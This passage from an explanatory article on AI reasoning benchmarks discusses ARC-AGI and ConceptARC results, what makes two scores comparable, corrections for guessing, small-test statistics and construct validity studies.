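Much of this drop comes from having to succeed five times. GPT-5.4 passed each use on 74% to 85% of tasks. If its successes were independent, it would pass all five on 34% of tasks, but it passed all five on 46.6%. To find out what the variety of uses adds, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed all five. Trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while trying one use five times did so 20.2% of the time. So most of the failures probably reflect general unreliability, and only a few depend on asking for something different.

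The paper also reports that models contradict rules they have correctly written as programs. On the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, when a model's program was correct but its answer to another part was wrong, the two agreed 21.1% of the time. A correct program is expected to disagree with a wrong answer, so how often the models made such mistakes is more informative. After writing a correct program, GPT-5.4 misjudged 90 of 3,185 pairs (3%), but 113 of the 639 new pairs it made up were wrong (18%).

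Testing several uses changes how the models compare. Kimi K2.5, an open model, solved the fewest ordinary test grids, 63.4%, compared with 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet the two did about equally well on all five uses, with 38.6% and 37.6%. Claude's score on the ordinary grids may depend more on practice with that format, since Anthropic has reportedly trained the model on these public tasks, but the study can't establish this.

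Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new tasks by hand, called P-ARC, which the models can't have seen. On these, the models solved 17% to 64% of the ordinary test grids and passed all five uses on only 1% to 8% of tasks. Some of this decline could be because the models hadn't seen the tasks before, but the team also thinks the new tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1. They kept a task if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, but they didn't measure how often people pass all five uses, so it is hard to say how poor a score of 8% is.

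## When two scores can be compared

The missing human score for P-ARC is an extreme case of a common problem. Researchers and companies often compare scores from tests run under different conditions. A gap between two scores is evidence about the solvers only if the conditions match.

### What has to match

Seven conditions matter most when comparing scores on reasoning puzzles. Each row of the table below gives two published scores that differ mainly because of one of these conditions. The first row comes from Chollet and colleagues' account of the 2025 contest, and the ConceptARC figures come from Beger and colleagues. The figures for people come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 crowd workers on the 800 public ARC tasks, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which describes the human trials for the second ARC test.

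| What differs | One score | The other score |
|---|---|---|
| Prior practice | CompressARC on ARC-AGI-2, no practice puzzles: 4% | NVARC, many artificial practice puzzles: 24% |
| Answer format | Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, requested format only: 60.2% | The same answers, other formats accepted: 72.5% |
| Number of attempts | People on ARC's public evaluation tasks, one attempt: 47.8% | The same people, three attempts: 64.2% |
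| Scoring unit | People on ARC-AGI-2, by test grid: 66% | By task: 75% |
| Input form | o3 on ConceptARC, pictures: 5.6% | o3, text: 77.1% |
| Tools | o3 on ConceptARC pictures, no Python: 5.6% | With Python: 29.2% |
| Human baseline | Average person on ARC's public evaluation tasks: 64.2% | Tasks that at least one person solved: 98.8% |

The two systems in the first row differ in size as well as practice. NVARC's model has 4 billion parameters and CompressARC has 76,000. But practice alone can produce a score gap at least as large as theirs. Extra examples of the same rules raised VARC's score from 17.6% to 77.4%.

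Accepting other answer formats can change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% on the same ConceptARC grids under both strict and lenient scoring, but it led Claude only when other formats didn't count. Typical format violations were brackets around the rows of a grid, or commas and slashes between them. These may matter to a developer who feeds answers into other software, but they have little to do with finding a puzzle's rule.

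Only 60.2% of people succeeded within two attempts, whereas 73% would have if everyone had a 47.8% chance on every attempt, because someone who has misunderstood the rule will often misunderstand it again. The crowd workers were told whether each attempt was right, and for most of the study they couldn't submit the same wrong grid twice. ARC Prize runs a model twice independently and counts the puzzle as solved if either run is correct, so two attempts don't mean the same thing for people and models.

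Extra attempts don't help all models equally. When Beger and colleagues ran three models three times on 48 grids, o3 averaged 74.3% and Claude 61.1%. But o3 was either right in all three runs or wrong in all three on 81.3% of the grids, and Claude on only 52.1%. These figures imply that o3 solved between 81% and 87% of the grids at least once, and Claude between 77% and 93%. So o3's 13-point lead with one attempt could disappear if each model had three.

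People's average score on ARC-AGI-2 is 75% by task but 66% by test grid. This is puzzling, because a task counts as solved only if every test grid is right, so the score by task should be lower. Chollet and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the 75% gives every task equal weight, while the 66% gives more weight to tasks that more people attempted. Anyone who wants to know whether a model has beaten people on ARC-AGI-2 has to choose between the two averages.

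Tools can lower a score as well as raise it. When the grids came as text, all three models did slightly worse with Python. The software around a model can affect its score just as much. Chollet and colleagues report that a program from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by having the model check and revise its answers. It also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

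One name can cover several models. The o3 that scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 was a preview and cost an estimated $200 per task. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort.

### Correcting for guessing

A multiple-choice test gives away some points to luck. Suppose a solver knows the answer to a share k of the puzzles and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its score will be

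s = k + (1 − k)c,

and solving this for k gives

k = (s − c)/(1 − c).

With eight options, c is 1/8, so a score of 56% becomes

(0.56 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.50.

Guessing almost never produces the right answer when the solver has to fill in a grid, so correcting for guessing leaves a score of 56% on ARC at 56%. The correction puts the two scores on the same scale, but it doesn't account for differences in how hard the puzzles are.

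The correction for guessing matters most when there are few options. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyses 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic problems. The number of options ranges from 2 to 19. A score of 60% is corrected to 20% with two options but to 58% with 19.

Kearns builds the guessing floor into a formula from *item response theory*, the branch of psychology that models how a person's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a right answer:

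p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the solver's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. For a very weak solver the second term is close to zero, so p is close to c.

The simple correction assumes that a solver either knows the answer or has no idea. A solver that can rule out six of eight options will guess right half the time, and the correction will count some of those guesses as known answers. Answer options can also contain clues that raise the score a solver can get without seeing the puzzle. A network that saw only PGM's answer options scored 22.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. WReN's 62.6% on that test becomes 57% if corrected using the 12.5% baseline and 52% using the 22.4% baseline. The lower figure may be too low, because WReN might have properly solved the puzzles that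 the other network got right from the options alone.

The correction also magnifies random error, since it divides by 1 − c. With eight options the standard error grows by about 14%, and with two options it doubles.

Guessing can often succeed even on some open grids. Beger and colleagues describe a ConceptARC task where the answer seems to be a cyan line either along the top or down the right side. A solver that notices this, but not the rule for choosing between the two, can guess and be right about half the time.

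### Which people, and how many of them

Every ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people, yet people failed on a quarter to a third of their attempts. The two-person standard describes the puzzles and does not mean that a typical person would score 100%.

A group's combined record can be nearly perfect even if its members are mediocre. On ARC's public evaluation tasks, LeGris and colleagues found an average of 64.2% after three attempts, with about ten people per task. If ten people each have a 64% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is

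1 − 0.36¹⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

The real figure was 98.8%, because some tasks are much harder than others. Similarly, people got 73% of the ConceptARC grids right on their first guess, but at least one person gave the intended rule for 476 of the 480 grids.

A fair comparison sets a group of people against a group of models. Beger and colleagues found that at least one of their three models gave the intended rule for 94.6% of the grids in text form. The best single model, o3, did so for 85.8%, even when they pooled its answers from several settings.

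A human score also depends on who takes the test. The two people who tested ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, more than 30 points above the crowd workers' average on the public evaluation tasks. Researchers have generally found the public tasks easier, so the gap must come mostly from the people and their circumstances. About a third of the crowd workers solved every evaluation task they tried and a sixth solved none, though each had at most five tasks. The o3 preview's 76% was well above the average crowd worker's score and well below the two testers' scores.

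Motivation probably explains some of the variation in human scores. LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described the solution adequately. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 testers $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that on ConceptARC, pretending to fail was always quicker than trying. They excluded 67 of their 482 participants for failing very easy tasks or writing nonsense explanations, which presumably raised the human average.

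Scores are also harder to compare when people give up. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation part of H-ARC left before finishing. The average human score would be 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but an AI score of 60% falls between them.

Human baselines can also change when later papers cite them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, states that the average crowd worker solves 77% of the public evaluation tasks, and attributes this figure to the New York University research by LeGris and colleagues. They reported an average of 64.2% for those tasks and 76.2% for the easier training tasks, so someone may have confused the two sets.

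Estimates of how long people take differ even more. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average ARC-AGI-1 task at about 30 seconds, but the crowd workers took more than four minutes per attempt on the training tasks and more than six on the evaluation tasks. Their times include drawing the answer and may include breaks. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-3* gives five minutes, while the earlier paper on that test gives an average of 2.7 minutes. Claims that a model is faster or slower than people need at least as much care as claims about accuracy.

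### The price of a small test

People can write only so many puzzles, so hand-made tests are small. If a model has a probability p of solving each of n independent puzzles, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50% on 120 tasks, the size of each of ARC-AGI-2's hidden sets, has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 59%. To halve the standard error, people would have to write 480 tasks.

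Very low scores are especially hard to rank. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and the search program that won the 2020 contest scored 1.6%. That is a difference of about two tasks out of 120. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise.

Researchers can compare two models more precisely on a small test if they record which tasks each model solved. Suppose one model solves 60 of 120 tasks and another solves 70. From the totals alone, the difference is 8.3 percentage points with a standard error of 6.4, so it could easily be due to chance. But suppose the records show that the second model solved 14 tasks the first one missed, and missed only 4 that the first one solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3% of the time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for benchmark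 developers to publish such records, arguing that their absence worsens validity problems. For a private test, developers could publish the results under task numbers without revealing the puzzles.

Reusing a small test makes its scores less reliable, even if nobody leaks a puzzle. Four contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants could keep whichever changes raised their scores, including changes that helped only on those 100 tasks.

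Luck alone can give the leading program a high score. If 1,000 programs each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, independently, their average score will be about 50%, but the best will probably score about 66%. On a fresh set of tasks, that program would score about 50%. The 2025 contest reduced this problem by using one hidden set of tasks for the running leaderboard and another for the final scores.

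Two sets should also be equally hard if their scores are to be compared. The sets in ARC-AGI-1 were not equally hard. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets. That is a big improvement, although tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

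A generator can make far more puzzles than people can make by hand, but extra puzzles from the same families add little information, as with GSM-Symbolic's variants. If a model solves either every puzzle in a family or none, 100,000 puzzles from 20 families count as only 20 observations, and the standard error of a 50% score is about 11 percentage points. By this measure, 120 hand-made tasks with 120 different rules are more informative.

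Even the 11-point figure is optimistic, because it is valid only if the 20 families were drawn at random from all the families of interest, but a programmer chose rules that were easy to code. A large generated set can measure very precisely how well a model does on the families in that set without showing how well it does on others. Hand-made tests have a milder version of this problem, since people write the puzzles that occur to them.

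### Does the test measure reasoning?

A comparison can be precise and fair but still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers check for this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

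About half of the papers in the review (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Only 32.4% compared models with people, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewers made judgement calls, and agreement was only moderate on the papers that two people reviewed. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

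Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Three of them bear directly on puzzle tests:

- **Sampling:** 12.3% of the benchmarks consisted entirely of material that happened to be available, and another 27.0% used some. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or *stratified* sampling, which draws a set number of items from each category.
- **Contamination:** Developers should test for it, keep some items hidden, and investigate whether the source material was already in common training data.
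- **Statistics:** Developers should report the number of items, explain why it is large enough, and give a margin of error for every main score.

A program can easily sample at random from the rules its author coded, but sampling from all possible rules is very hard because nobody has a list of them. Stratified sampling is more realistic. ConceptARC does something like it, with ten tasks for each of 16 concepts.

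Bean and colleagues also suggest using generated tasks to keep a benchmark up to date, though these don't prevent family learning. For strict answer formats, they recommend testing formatting separately and letting models retry. This would have helped to separate Claude's formatting errors on ConceptARC from its reasoning errors.

#### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Kearns, a member of the reviewers' team, tried to measure construct validity directly. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. The scores should also be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities, which is *discriminant validity*. Without discriminant validity, a "reasoning" test might only be measuring how good a model is overall.

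Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns used results for 4,395 open models on the 19 groups of BIG-Bench Hard questions and found an average correlation of 0.64 between groups. The average was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict.

Kearns then used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain the correlations. In its simplest form,

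x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of scores, f its hidden abilities, L how much each ability contributes to each score, and e the error particular to each test. This found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared and rose with model size. Kearns's own version lets size influence the hidden abilities. It also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped way that scores rise with ability. It found two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36%.

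Transforming the scores seems to have removed the factor that was mostly a proxy for size. Kearns credits the new model, but a version with transformed scores and no information about size also produced factors of 41% and 37%. So how many abilities a set of scores appears to reflect can depend on how researchers treat guessing and the ends of the scale.

Kearns also tested whether the hidden abilities could predict scores on a group of questions left out of the analysis. The new method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best existing method and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant. Many of the 4,395 models are probably closely related. An earlier study that Kearns discusses reduced a set of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

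The approach is promising, but it can't yet establish that a test measures reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) extends the search for convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks, including safety tests. A similar study of puzzle tests could check whether, after allowing for model size, models' scores on Raven-style matrices, number series and ARC tasks correlate more closely with each other than with trivia scores.

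### What a high score supports

Brute-force search can solve even hidden puzzles. The best entry in the 2020 ARC contest solved about 20% of the private tasks, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one entry, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible programs. Nearly half of the test was therefore open to a method that Chollet and colleagues didn't want to reward.

The table assumes that the conditions match, the score is well outside the margin of error, and the puzzles have no obvious giveaways:

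| Kind of test | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed generated set | The model can answer these particular puzzles | It may have memorised them or practised the families |
| Generated set with fresh seeds | It can solve new puzzles from these families | It may have practised the families, and may fail on others |
| Generated set with held-out rules | It can apply rules that were missing from its training | The rules may share parts with practised ones, and outsiders can rarely check a commercial model's training |
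| Public curated set | It can solve these published puzzles, which may have many different rules | It may have memorised the answers or trained on close copies |
| Private curated set | It can solve unseen puzzles in this format, within the range its authors thought of | It may have practised on many similar puzzles or relied on brute-force search |
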